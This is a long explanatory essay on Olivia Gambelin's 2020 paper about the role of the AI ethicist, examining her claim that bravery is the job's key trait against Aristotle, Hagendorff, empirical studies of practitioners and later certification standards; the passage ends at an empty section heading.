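# Olivia Gambelin's essay "Brave: what it means to be an AI Ethicist"

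## What is the essay, and what job does it describe?

*Brave: what it means to be an AI Ethicist* (2020) is a five-page essay by Olivia Gambelin about a job that companies had only begun to fill around 2018. An AI ethicist applies knowledge of ethics to the design, development and use of particular AI systems. Gambelin thought it was still unclear what an AI ethicist should do or know, so she offers a "preliminary definition". Her central claim is that the job depends on one character trait, bravery, by which she means being ready to voice an ethical objection at work despite the personal consequences.

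Gambelin is an AI ethicist herself. She founded Ethical Intelligence, a firm that advises companies on AI ethics. Its clients range from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies in health care, finance and media, according to her publisher's biography, Kogan Page's *Olivia Gambelin*. She also sat on the founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, the Springer journal that published the essay, and later wrote a book for business leaders, *Responsible AI: Implementing an Ethical Approach in Your Organization*. Her firm sells the kind of help she thinks companies need, so she had a stake in the argument.

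The essay has two dates because it appeared online in October 2020, in the journal's first batch of articles, but is on pages 87 to 91 of a first volume dated 2021. In the opening editorial, *Past the tipping point?*, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty (2020) wrote that readers would find peer-reviewed original work alongside "thought leadership pieces" by members of the editorial board. They did not say which kind Gambelin's essay was.

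### Why companies began to hire AI ethicists

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) traces the hiring for this job to a run of public crises. One was the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum. Others concerned racial bias in facial recognition and in the scores that predict whether a defendant will flee before trial, and tools that technology companies had developed for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California, most of whom had responsibility for ethics somewhere in their job description. Nearly all of the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed.

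Thomas Davenport's *What does an AI ethicist do?* profiles Tim O'Brien, who held an early version of the job at Microsoft. O'Brien asked for a full-time post in AI policy and ethics and started it in May 2018. He had spent much of the previous 15 years persuading developers to build on Microsoft's platforms, and his formal preparation in ethics consisted of a Jesuit high school and some business law classes during an MBA. He described the role as "advocacy and evangelism", and he spent his time on conference speeches, customer meetings and a research project on how attitudes to privacy differ between countries. Salesforce announced its own ethics chief in 2018, according to *Responsibility is not only a role*, a report by the IT company Kainos. In 2019 the consultancy KPMG listed the AI ethicist among the five AI hires that a company most needed.

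The job had no standard title. Merve Hickok, a researcher in AI policy, told Kainos that the same responsibilities might fall to a chief AI ethics officer, a chief trust officer, an ethical AI lead or a trust and safety policy adviser. The people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed struggled to say how their companies defined ethics, or whether the person in charge of it belonged with the lawyers, the researchers, the product designers or the corporate responsibility staff. Those in charge of ethics had no clear regulation to point to and, unlike colleagues in charge of security or legal affairs, no established practice to follow.

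In *You Got To Have A Strong Backbone To Be In This Career*, an Analytics India Magazine interview about the essay, Gambelin instead attributes the confusion to poor education about ethics. She says that everyone makes ethical decisions daily, so everyone assumes they can make them for a business too. She agrees that they can, but says the scale is different because an AI system will repeat the decision many times. In her view, the role is "very straightforward" once people see where it fits into decision-making. She concedes a lot with that condition, since the interviewees in California could not work out where the role fits.

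The vagueness also led people to suspect companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics staff to improve a company's image without changing what the company does. Masa Sweidan (2021), in *The Chief AI Ethics Officer*, reports the charge that companies create these posts as a publicity stunt or to keep regulators away, and quotes Ben Wagner's remark that ethics in this setting comes down to "pre-empting and preventing legislation". A company can do this even with a sincere ethicist, if that person has no influence over products. A definition like Gambelin's therefore has some practical use, because anyone who knows what the job requires can check whether a company lets its ethicist do it.

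### The field and the job

Gambelin first asks what an ethicist is in the context of AI, then what responsibilities a company adds, and finally turns to bravery. She initially defines the ethicist as someone who knows ethics as a discipline and can apply its abstract theory to a concrete case. According to Connor Wright (2021), in a summary of the essay also titled *Brave*, the ethicist uses moral principles to work out what is right and wrong where AI is concerned, applies the result to the example at hand, and then presents it to colleagues without putting them on the defensive.

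Suppose a bank wants to score loan applicants partly by their postcode. Everyone at the bank may believe in fairness and still not know whether to go ahead. Somebody has to ask what the postcode is a proxy for, which applicants would be worse off, and whether the bank could justify that to them. An ethicist is trained to work through such questions.

People disagree about how far training can take anyone. Gambelin told Analytics India Magazine that ethics is "very formulaic", though few people who work in AI realise it. Metcalf and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think debates about human values cannot be resolved, and they warn that companies may close them too early by turning them into procedures. Gambelin does not need so strong a claim, because there can be ethicists as long as some people know better than others how to work through a moral question, even if they do not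 all reach the same answer.

She also distinguishes the job from the field. AI ethics is the study and practice of addressing the moral questions that AI systems raise, and many professions contribute to it. In a later interview with the investment firm William Blair, Gambelin described it as "the practice of implementing our human values into our technology". She calls the AI ethicist "only one piece to the puzzle of AI Ethics", in a line that Sweidan quotes. She attributes part of the confusion to the job title, which is so close to the field's name that people assume only the AI ethicist has the power to change anything in the field.

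Wright illustrates the distinction with the self-driving car. An ethicist can comment on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Engineers have to understand how such reasoning could become code. Members of the public, especially older people, can tell the company what they need the vehicle to do for them. This last group is easy to leave out, but the car would be worse without their input. Whom the technology serves also depends on practical matters that the trolley problem doesn't raise, such as whether an eighty-year-old passenger can climb in without help.

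The distinction guards against other employees treating ethics as the ethicist's business, which Sweidan warns would leave one person with the whole responsibility. Ray Eitel-Porter, who led Accenture's work on responsible AI, told Kainos that some larger technology companies gave ethics to one person or team, and everyone else stopped worrying about it.

### What work in a company adds

Wright thinks an ethicist in industry needs to be proficient in how the company designs, develops and deploys the system in question, and that this matters more than a command of every ethical theory. The ethicist also has to know what the law requires, because much of the work goes beyond it. In the interview, Gambelin gives the example of Facebook's targeted advertising, which she takes to be legal but objects to because of how the company collects people's data. She adds that "good ethics means good business",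 since customers stay with companies they trust. She gives no evidence for this, and she has an interest in believing it because she sells ethical advice. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees made a more modest claim, that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot.

An AI ethicist can be proficient without being a programmer. Gambelin told Analytics India Magazine that she does not code and that ethicists are better off not coding, because someone absorbed in the code loses sight of the larger questions. "We are not there to ask how, we are there to ask why," she said. But to ask why, an ethicist needs to understand roughly how the system works. Gambelin's example is the difference between supervised learning, in which developers train a system on examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the system finds patterns in unlabelled data.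 An ethicist might ask who chose the labels in the first case, and what the patterns mean and who will act on them in the second. She also sees not being a programmer as an advantage, since most people who use an AI system are not programmers either.

Gambelin's ethicist has a grounding in moral theory and a working knowledge of the technology. This description did not match the people who held such jobs at the time. Most of the 17 people in *Owning Ethics* had strong backgrounds in computer science, and only one came from the humanities. O'Brien came from marketing. Gambelin's description was closer to a proposal about whom companies should hire than an account of whom they had hired.

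The next requirement is objectivity. The ethicist has to keep a level head in ethically charged situations, and Wright says that, as a side effect, colleagues may start to rely on the ethicist to assign responsibility whenever a product turns out to have an ethical fault. In the interview Gambelin goes further and says that ethicists must detach themselves from their feelings and even their "personal ethical framework". They then need another standard to judge by, and she suggested one to Kainos, saying that in a small company the ethicist typically asks which values the staff are designing for, whether from company policy or from society at large. These two sources can conflict, as the Facebook example shows, and an ethicist who has set personal convictions aside will find it hard to choose between them.

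Much of the rest of the job is talking to people. In large companies, Gambelin told Kainos, the ethicist often moves between teams and asks how they make decisions. She wants someone who has empathy and can open communication across the organisation. She jokes that she is part therapist, because she starts most meetings by telling the other person that they are not a bad person. She does this because people stop listening when they hear that everything they did was wrong and will cause harm. So the ethicist assumes good intentions and presents the review as a way to make sure the technology fulfils them. This approach suits a team that has overlooked something better than it suits managers who understand the harm and have decided to accept it.

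Empathy also helps the ethicist understand how a bad decision came about. Wright's example is IBM, which released facial recognition technology despite its problems with bias. Wright thinks it is unhelpful to ask why the company released a harmful product, because the question presumes that somebody weighed the harm and found reasons to release the product anyway. Wright suggests that the staff may have lacked information about the potential for bias, or may have been under pressure inside the company to release, but does not claim that either happened. These causes are less alike than the heading "illogical" suggests. People who lack information can reason well and still go wrong, and better testing would help them. Pressure to release depends on who holds power in the company, and being aware of it does not remove it. Wright adds that the ethicist should be sensitive to such factors without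 excusing what the company did.

### The comparison with medical ethics

To show that the role is not strange, Gambelin points to hospitals. She told Analytics India Magazine that medicine has clearly defined roles for ethicists, while technology companies are still deciding how much power to give theirs, whether leadership will back them and which team they should join. She also finds computer scientists "very opposed" to working with ethicists. According to Sweidan, clinical ethicists typically work for large academic medical centres, where they help patients, families and medical teams with dilemmas about treatment. They reason from four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

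The comparison holds best for expertise. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for placing ethicists in teams that develop medical AI, is based on the same comparison. Just as a clinical ethicist has to understand the particular clinical situation, an ethicist on an AI project needs a basic grasp of machine learning and of the setting where people will use the system. Neither ethicist needs to be able to do the doctor's or the engineer's work.

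The comparison with clinical ethics is weaker when it comes to the setting. A clinical ethicist usually advises on one patient and can consult the patient or the family. An AI ethicist advises on a system that may affect a great many people, few of whom will ever meet the team that built it. Doctors also answer to an outside body. In Britain, as Kainos notes, the General Medical Council sets the standards they use to make ethical judgments. In 2020 an AI ethicist who objected to a product had no comparable code to cite. The profession has been slow to catch up. In a paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute after the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the trade body techUK still listed the lack of clear role definitions among the main gaps holding back people who do this work.

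## Why does Gambelin put bravery first?

AI ethicists have no professional code, and sometimes no law, to support them when they object to a product. They have only their own reasoning and the willingness to voice it, and Gambelin thinks the willingness matters most. When Analytics India Magazine asked her why, she said bravery was a "common theme" in her conversations with other AI ethicists. She said an ethicist can work out a beautiful solution and write the most comprehensive ethics charter, but none of it will get anywhere if they are afraid to speak up in the room.

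Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. The AI ethicist may be the only person in the room who objects to a product.
2. The objection may cost the company profit, which gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.
3. Where regulation is missing, the ethicist shoulders responsibility for the harm a product may do.
4. If the company drops the product, colleagues may make the ethicist a scapegoat.
5. Objecting is therefore costly, and an ethicist who is not ready to bear the cost will stay silent.
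6. However skilled they are, ethicists who stay silent achieve nothing.
7. So bravery is the most important quality in an AI ethicist.

Wright reports that an AI ethicist may be the only person to object, that objecting may mean losing profit, and that the ethicist may be made a scapegoat. Wright also quotes a phrase about colleagues "silenced by a profit margin". *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) quotes Gambelin's remark that ethicists "shoulder responsibility" and explains that she means responsibility for AI's possible harms when there is no regulation.

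A lack of rules leaves people other than ethicists open to blame too. Griffin and colleagues (2024), in a study of ethical wisdom among AI developers, quote one who said that people who complain now "come back to you", although developers have no explicit guidelines to follow. This is only one remark, but it suggests that anyone who makes the decision can be blamed for it. The ethicist's position differs mainly because the company hired them to have an answer.

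Responsibility for harm also gives the ethicist a selfish reason to object, since staying silent about a product that later hurts people is risky. The argument works only if the risk of objecting weighs more heavily than the risk of staying silent. It probably does, because the people the ethicist works with every day react to an objection at once, while the harm may take years to appear and falls mostly on strangers.

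### A lawful product that should not launch

Suppose a company runs a budgeting app. Its engineers have trained a model to predict from a customer's spending when they are about to run out of money. The company plans to show them an advertisement for an expensive short-term loan at that moment. The lender has a licence, customers agreed to this use of their data when they signed up, and the company's lawyers see no problem. The finance team expects the feature to bring in four million pounds in its first year.

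The company's ethicist asks how the engineers trained the model and learns that they counted a prediction as a success whenever the customer took the loan, whether or not the customer could repay it. The model therefore picks out the people most likely to accept a loan, many of them because they are desperate. She concludes that the feature should not launch.

At the launch meeting nobody else objects. If she stays silent, it may be years before anyone asks why, if anyone ever does. If she objects and wins, the company loses four million pounds that everyone in the room was counting on. She cannot point to the customer debts she prevented, because they never happened, so she is easy to blame when the company misses its target. Gambelin calls such a refusal a "hard no" and admits that delivering one in a boardroom may be terrifying.

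A moratorium, a temporary halt to the use or sale of a technology, can make the ethicist's position easier. As Wright explains, people may then blame the delay on society "not being ready" rather than on the ethicist being difficult. For example, a regulator might suspend loan advertisements of this kind while it drafts rules, and the ethicist would no longer have to answer for the lost revenue.

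The relief may not last, because the rules that follow a moratorium can be weak. Suppose the regulator ends the moratorium after six months and requires only that each advertisement state the interest rate. The company adds a line of text and the feature is lawful again, though it still targets customers when they are most desperate. The ethicist has to object a second time, and her colleagues can now reply that the regulator has reviewed the feature and allowed it.

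Wright's example of a product that meets only the legal minimum is an AI system whose raw data the company keeps private from outsiders in one country, where the law requires it, but not in another. The company has complied with the law, yet Wright thinks the ethicist may still need to step in to stop it from damaging its reputation. Reputation is an odd reason to put first, because people in the second country have the same interest in privacy as people in the first, even if nobody ever finds out what the company is doing.

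### If good ethics is good business, why is bravery necessary?

Reputation matters so much here because Gambelin claims that good ethics is good business. In the interview she calls the standards beyond what the law requires "soft ethics", and says that a company cannot survive without the trust it earns by meeting them. If she is right, an ethicist who blocks a harmful product is saving the company money, and it is hard to see why this should take bravery, since an accountant does not usually need courage to report an expensive mistake.

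Gambelin says the ethicist has to tell the company that "you may profit in the short term", but that in the long term the product will destroy it. This takes bravery even though the ethicist is trying to protect the company. Managers whose bonuses depend on this year's sales have reason to resist someone who is protecting the company's next ten years, and the ethicist cannot prove a forecast about reputation. It takes nerve to ask a board to give up four million pounds now because of a loss that might not come.

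But the answer covers only products whose harm eventually hurts the company too. Hayes-Mota, in *AI Can Answer Medical Questions*, makes the same business case for health care and is more specific about how the company suffers: through regulatory penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation that can take years to undo. A company whose product is lawful has little to fear from penalties, and less to fear from lawsuits. Its reputation suffers only if people find out about the harm and care. Customers of the budgeting app may never learn why the advertisement appeared when it did. Gambelin's example of Facebook raises the same problem. She asks whether its targeted advertising violates her dignity, yet advertising has remained the company's main source of income.

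An ethicist needs bravery most when good ethics is bad business even in the long run. The ethicist then has to tell the company to give up the money because the product wrongs people, and Gambelin's advice on what to tell a board does not help with that. She still keeps to the business case. In October 2025 the podcast *The Rip Current* introduced her as someone fighting to make Silicon Valley clients understand that good ethics are good business, and called this "a tough gig". The clients would need less convincing if the profits were obvious, though managers do sometimes overlook long-term gains.

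### Is bravery the most important trait?

Gambelin makes a good case that an AI ethicist needs something besides knowledge. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), which cites a 2016 meta-analysis, ethicists are no more moral than other people. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, cites similar research about ethics professors and a study in which ethical principles had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. This research doesn't prove that the missing quality is bravery. For example, one of the papers Hagendorff cites asks whether ethicists steal more books, which a lack of courage wouldn't explain.

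The step from calling bravery necessary to calling it most important is weaker. Gambelin reasons that even skilled ethicists' work achieves nothing if they do not speak. The same reasoning applies to judgement, because brave ethicists do no good if they cannot tell a harmful product from a harmless one. Suppose the budgeting app's customers would pay more in overdraft charges without the loan than the loan would cost them. Blocking the advertisement might then leave them worse off, and an ethicist too timid to object would have done less harm.

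The same applies to authority. If the product manager thanks the ethicist for her view and launches anyway, customers see the advertisement they would have seen had she said nothing. Wright describes the ethicist as possibly the only member of a team to veto a product, but a veto requires authority, and Gambelin concedes that companies have not settled who has it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews with ethics workers, reports that they relied on persuasion and diplomacy because their companies' structures had not changed. In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) reflects on holding such a job at an academic institution and lists ambiguous objectives and conflict of interest among its difficulties. A brave person may find it easier to raise these problems with an employer, but somebody else has to solve them.

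Gambelin could reply that bravery is the trait AI ethicists most often lack, which would make it the most important one even if they need other traits just as much. Her conversations with other ethicists give this some support, as does a passage in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* that criticizes training in the virtues for concentrating on prudence and treating fortitude, or moral courage, as a niche concern. But Gambelin does not say in the interview how many ethicists she spoke to or what she asked them. People are also more likely to notice that they were afraid to speak than that they judged badly, so a lack of judgement would rarely come up as a common theme.

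### Courage and rashness

Aristotle did not separate bravery from judgement in this way. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross, 1908), he describes courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Brave people fear and face the right things, for the right motive, in the right way and at the right time. Cowards fear too much, including things they should not fear at all. Rash people are overconfident about real dangers, and Aristotle suspects many of them of pretending. They wish for danger beforehand but draw back once they are in it.

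Both halves of this description fit people who might work at a company. A rash ethicist might flatly reject every product with a flaw. This takes nerve, and it counts as bravery if bravery is just the readiness to object despite the consequences. But colleagues will soon stop listening, even when the loan advertisement comes up. Another ethicist might give fierce conference talks about principles and then go quiet when the finance team presents its forecast. A brave ethicist, in Aristotle's sense, would get small faults fixed without a confrontation and refuse outright only when the case deserves it.

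Aristotle reserved courage in the strict sense for facing death in battle, so Gambelin uses the word more broadly than he did. He also thought it right to fear disgrace. But he suggested that we should not fear evils that do not come from our own vice, and a scapegoat's disgrace is undeserved. It therefore seems fair to extend his account to an ethicist who risks their reputation or career.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle held that a virtue of character is fully developed only in combination with practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see which action the reasons favour on each occasion. Gambelin's claim is more plausible if she means bravery in this full sense, because a brave ethicist will also judge well, but then she is no longer ranking bravery above judgement. If she means only the readiness to speak, bravery is separate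 from judgement, and her argument gives no reason to rank it higher.

Gambelin remarks that speaking up is difficult the first few times and becomes easier with practice. Aristotle also thought that people acquire virtues by practising them, but he listed experience among five things that people mistake for courage. Professional soldiers seem brave because they have learned which alarms are false, and they are the first to run when the danger becomes too great. Similarly, an ethicist's tenth objection may come easily because she has got used to confrontation, or because she has learned which objections her managers do not mind. We can tell which explanation is right only when objecting would mean a real loss for her.

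### Fortitude in Hagendorff's framework

Hagendorff, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Tübingen, ranks courage lower than Gambelin does. He argues that lists of ethical principles have had little effect on how people build AI, and that companies should cultivate character as well. He groups the principles that recur in published guidelines and matches each group to one of four basic virtues, which are justice, honesty, responsibility and care. A just engineer, for example, will want to avoid discriminating against people whether or not a guideline on fairness tells them to.

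Hagendorff then adds two "second-order" virtues, prudence and fortitude, which help people live up to the basic four. Prudence means knowing oneself well enough to notice one's own biases. Fortitude is the will to stick to one's ideals under pressure from colleagues, superiors, money or deadlines, and it includes the courage to speak up. In one of his examples, which is close to Gambelin's boardroom, managers order a team to bring a risky product to market as fast as possible, and someone insists on piloting it first. He cites her essay among works on virtues that people can acquire, including courage.

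Hagendorff does not rank fortitude above prudence, so he avoids the difficulty in Gambelin's argument. He also makes fortitude serve other virtues, which is sensible because a person can stick bravely to a bad ideal. He wants everyone who works on AI to have these virtues, including researchers, engineers and managers. If two engineers at the launch meeting shared the ethicist's doubts and said so, she would not be the only one objecting, and speaking would be easier for her. Wright similarly suggests that companies should spread several ethicists across the organisation, but thinks each of them would still need bravery.

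Hagendorff's account of prudence also raises a problem for any company that wants to hire a brave ethicist. He cites research which found that people who expect to act ethically in a situation often do not when it arises. A candidate who promises in an interview to refuse a harmful product may sincerely mean it and still not do it. A record of past objections would be better evidence, though few people new to the job will have one.

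To show how strong the pressures are, Hagendorff cites experiments such as Solomon Asch's on conformity and Stanley Milgram's on obedience, in which many ordinary people went along with a group or an authority against their own judgement. These results support Gambelin's view that speaking up is hard, and suggest that a company takes a risk if it relies on one person to do it. Hagendorff believes that people can learn fortitude at any age, but he did not test this on people who work in AI. Alongside training, he recommends workplace changes such as less time pressure, managers who set a good example and more openness to outside criticism. With these changes, an ethicist would need less bravery to make the same objection.

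## How have others used the essay in describing ethics as a profession?

Sweidan and Wright, two employees of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote about Gambelin's essay in 2021. Sweidan used its distinction between the field of AI ethics and the job of AI ethicist, while Wright was more interested in bravery.

Sweidan's column was about chief AI ethics officers, and the institute reprinted it that summer in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). Gambelin's distinction supports Sweidan's warning against leaving ethics to one person. Sweidan also rejects having a general ethics officer who covers the whole business and gets some training in AI, because the role would no longer cover the problems specific to AI. Sweidan favours a specialist who coordinates ethical work that the rest of the company does.

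Yet Sweidan ends by saying that the post's success will "ultimately boil down to the individual that is hired", which is hard to reconcile with the warning about relying on one person. Sweidan also says the job requires trust above all, whereas Gambelin would say bravery. Trust and bravery can conflict, since product managers may find it easiest to trust an ethicist who never delays a launch.

In the summary that the institute reprinted in its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Wright "wholeheartedly" agrees with Gambelin about bravery. Wright expects that spreading several ethicists through a company would also help people notice and discuss ethical problems much sooner. Whether the ethicists would need less bravery depends on where they work. With one ethicist on each product team, the one at the budgeting app's launch meeting would still be the only person objecting,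 but if three attended that meeting, only the first to speak would need much bravery.

### What employers and practitioners look for

Rismani and Moon, two researchers at McGill University in Canada, collected data, whereas Sweidan and Wright wrote commentary. Rismani and Moon cite the essay as one of the few scholarly descriptions of the AI ethicist's job, and point out that there was little empirical research on what AI ethicists do or which skills they need.

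Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired for terms such as "AI ethicist" and "responsible AI lead". Few of the results were relevant, so they added postings from mailing lists. They collected 94 postings and kept 79, all for jobs in companies or non-profits that involved putting AI ethics into practice. They also interviewed 14 people who had held such a job for at least three months. They identified seven occupations from the postings and interviews.

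| Occupation | Job postings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 |
| Manager | 7 | 5 |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 |
| Director | 4 | 2 |

A few postings did not fit any of these, including two for a "data ethicist".

More than half of the postings, 42 of the 79, were for technical researchers, data scientists or engineers. Gambelin thinks ethicists are better off not coding, but she defines the job more narrowly than Rismani and Moon, who use "AI ethicist" and "responsible AI practitioner" for the same people. By her distinction, an engineer who writes software to detect bias works in AI ethics without being an AI ethicist. The seven occupations therefore describe the field more than the job she was trying to define.

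The closest match to the ethicist Gambelin describes is the researcher in law, philosophy or social science. Even for that role, employers wanted some programming and data analysis, along with knowledge of regulation and skill at bringing people together. Interviewees said it was very difficult to recruit anyone with that range. People who held responsible AI jobs had often specialised in one or two disciplines and learned to work with the others.

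The job postings for managers mostly listed technical degrees such as computer science, yet most of the five managers interviewed had studied something non-technical, such as philosophy, media studies or policy. The interviews therefore support Gambelin's idea that an ethicist can come from outside engineering more than the postings do.

### The one mention of bravery

Rismani and Moon use the word "brave" in describing only one occupation, the policy analyst, who interprets policies and puts them into effect inside an organisation. They had four job postings and one interviewee, a lawyer with a master's degree in technology law. The need to be "brave" and to challenge the status quo "consistently over a long time" came up in the interview, while the postings instead listed sound judgement and outstanding personal integrity.

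The analyst describes a somewhat different kind of bravery from Gambelin's, and someone might manage one but not the other. Gambelin pictures a frightening refusal in a boardroom, whereas the analyst's is asking unwelcome questions for years.

Rismani and Moon write that directors, too, should be able to challenge the status quo, but that a director most needs "a strong and clear commitment to the company values". A director who thinks those values are the problem would find it hard to meet both expectations.

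Rismani and Moon interviewed 14 people, which is too few to refute Gambelin's ranking, and one interviewee is not enough to support it. If the 14 had been a random sample and exactly one had mentioned bravery, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of practitioners who would mention it would run from almost none to about a third. But the sample was not random, because Rismani and Moon found their interviewees through their own contacts, online searches and conference papers. They also asked about skills, knowledge and values in general, so someone who regularly needed courage might not have thought to mention it. The job postings are even weaker evidence, because companies have little reason to advertise for people who will resist them.

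Rismani and Moon found three traits across all the roles: an ability to work with people from other disciplines, good communication, and curiosity. Interviewees put the most weight on working across disciplines. They often described themselves as translators, because a word like "fairness" can mean one thing to a statistician and another to a lawyer. This ranking differs from Gambelin's, but it has exceptions, since most of the engineering postings put little emphasis on communication.

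Some of what Rismani and Moon call advocacy may be bravery. Many of their interviewees had created their own roles or moved into new ones, and some had to keep answering questions such as why the company should pay for an ethics assessment. It takes nerve to keep making a case that colleagues doubt, but an advocate also has to stay on good terms with them, which is why the interviewees talked so much about listening and persuasion.

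The study covers only English-language data, mainly from North America and Europe, and its last postings date from March 2022. Demand has grown a lot since then. *AI ethics and governance in the job market*, an analysis of job postings, finds that employers now seek more than 100,000 professionals a year with expertise in AI ethics and governance, concentrated most heavily in the financial and information sectors. This figure is not a count of AI ethicists, because many of the jobs may require only some knowledge of ethics.

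### Is there one profession to define?

Rismani and Moon's interviewees disagreed about the future of their jobs. Some expected that everyone in a company would eventually be responsible for the ethical side of AI, which would make the role Gambelin defined temporary. Many others thought that companies would still need people who work only on AI ethics.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, raises a different doubt, which is whether one person could do everything that goes by the name of AI ethics. Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, does not cite Gambelin. He divides the field into three kinds of work:

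- **Ethics and AI** compares what a system does, and the goal it serves, with moral and political commitments that people already hold. For the budgeting app, this means asking whether a company may use a prediction that someone is about to run out of money to sell them a loan.
- **Ethics in AI** builds such commitments into the system's design. The app's engineers might retrain the model so that a prediction counts as a success only if the customer can repay.
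- **Ethics of AI** studies how a system and the setting in which people use it shape each other. A researcher might find that customers with savings ignore the advertisement, while customers without any start to rely on the loans every month.

Ratti illustrates why the setting matters with an algorithm that American hospitals used to predict patients' health risks. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because its designers had used spending on health care as a sign of illness. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care, so nobody could have seen the fault by looking at the algorithm alone.

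Ratti thinks each kind of work requires different training. Judging a system against existing commitments requires expertise in law or in moral and political philosophy, but only a basic grasp of AI. Building values into a system requires expertise in AI and in how organisations work, and enough philosophy to talk to philosophers. Studying a system in its setting requires applied ethics, philosophy of technology and social science, and a better understanding of AI than the first kind of work does. Ratti concludes that no AI ethicist can reasonably claim to cover all of this.

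Gambelin's ethicist only partly fits this scheme, because she has the training Ratti associates with judging systems from outside but works in a company, where he thinks much of the design work takes place. He adds that ethicists in companies have to persuade their colleagues, so they need to understand corporate life in a way outside critics need not. Gambelin would agree, since she also asks for business experience and communication skills.

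Gambelin and Ratti differ over the refusal to launch. Ratti treats judging whether a system is acceptable mainly as a matter for regulation, and leaves people in companies to build the resulting commitments into their products. But better design may not make the budgeting app acceptable. Even if its model predicted repayment perfectly, the app would show people a loan at their most desperate moment, and the company would have to decide whether to do that at all. If the law permits it, someone inside the company has to raise the question. Gambelin's essay is useful because it describes that job, which Ratti's division of labour tends to leave out.

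Ratti's scheme also suggests that the need for bravery comes more from the ethicist's position than from ethics as a subject. A university philosopher who argues that opaque systems violate a right to an explanation is also judging AI, but doing so does not usually cost an employer money. Gambelin's claim is more plausible for ethicists in industry than for AI ethicists in general.

### Who counts as an AI ethicist?

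Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, list the ethicist's qualifications among the field's unsettled questions, along with how much speculation about the future belongs in AI ethics. Cocchiaro and Morley (2024) are more definite in *Who is an AI Ethicist*, arguing that AI ethicists should be experts and proposing a rule of thumb for identifying them. They thought the few existing studies of the profession had not yet discussed what expertise and skills its members should have. Gambelin had begun to discuss this in 2020, but her five-page essay had little room to explain how to tell whether a particular person qualifies.

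That gap matters more as more people call themselves AI ethicists. Clark (2024), in *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, a commentary on Cocchiaro and Morley's work, complains that AI ethicists became common in under two years, especially in academia, and asks where they all came from. Clark calls their role and expertise "a mess". Bravery does not show who is qualified, because someone who knows nothing about ethics can object to a product as firmly as someone who has studied ethics for years.

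Cocchiaro and Morley compare AI ethicists with health care ethics consultants, much as Gambelin compares them with hospital ethicists. Ratti notes that clinical ethics already has standardised training and textbooks. AI ethics is only beginning to acquire them.

### An official job description

The European standards bodies have since written their own definition. In September 2025 they circulated a draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), intended as a basis for certifying people. The final version took effect in Estonia on 17 August 2026, according to the national standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026).

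The draft lists eleven competences, including ethical reasoning, auditing, mediation and the ability to tell ethical concerns from legal ones. It describes AI ethicists as advisers rather than judges, and leaves final decisions to the organisation's leaders and other relevant parties. It also requires an internal committee to carry out moral deliberation, which a company must never entrust to one ethicist or even a group of them.

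These rules would change what happens at the budgeting app's launch meeting. The ethicist would explain the problem with the loan advertisement, a committee would deliberate, and the company's leaders would decide. Colleagues would find it harder to scapegoat someone who had only given advice. But the ethicist would have no veto, and the draft's duty of strict confidentiality would limit what they could say outside the company if the leaders went ahead. The draft does require a contract that protects the ethicist's independence, and it recommends safeguards for whistle-blowers.

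The draft requires knowledge and skills but only recommends what it calls attitudes, which would include bravery. This makes sense for certification, since an examiner can check qualifications and past impact assessments but can't test for courage any better than an employer can.

The British civil service divides the job by seniority, which Gambelin does not. The UK government's *Data and artificial intelligence (AI) ethicist* requires the most junior ethicists to have only an awareness of how to manage relationships with stakeholders, meaning they can say who the stakeholders are and what matters to them. Senior ethicists develop policy and advise project teams. Gambelin's description fits the senior posts better, because it would be unreasonable to expect someone in their first year to deliver a "hard no" to a board.

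## Is individual bravery enough to change what a company does?

An ethicist of any rank can give a "hard no" and the company can still launch the product. If a company rewards its staff for shipping on time and gives the ethicist no say over what ships, objecting harms the ethicist a great deal and changes very little. A braver ethicist would only suffer more for the same result. On this view, Gambelin asks individuals to make up for a fault in how companies work.

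Much of the evidence for this objection comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila. Smart worked at Google Research and the other three at Stanford University. In 2022 they spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics and asked more than 150 people for interviews. Of the 25 who agreed, most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed the people who risked the most by speaking.

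Ali and colleagues call the ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have little authority in the company and must rely on persuasion to change things. The underlying problem is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policies and its actual practices or results. A company might publish a principle of fairness that nobody applies, or review every product for fairness without ever changing one as a result. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. Most of the interviewees found engineers and product managers friendly and willing to help, but still struggled to get their recommendations adopted.

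### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

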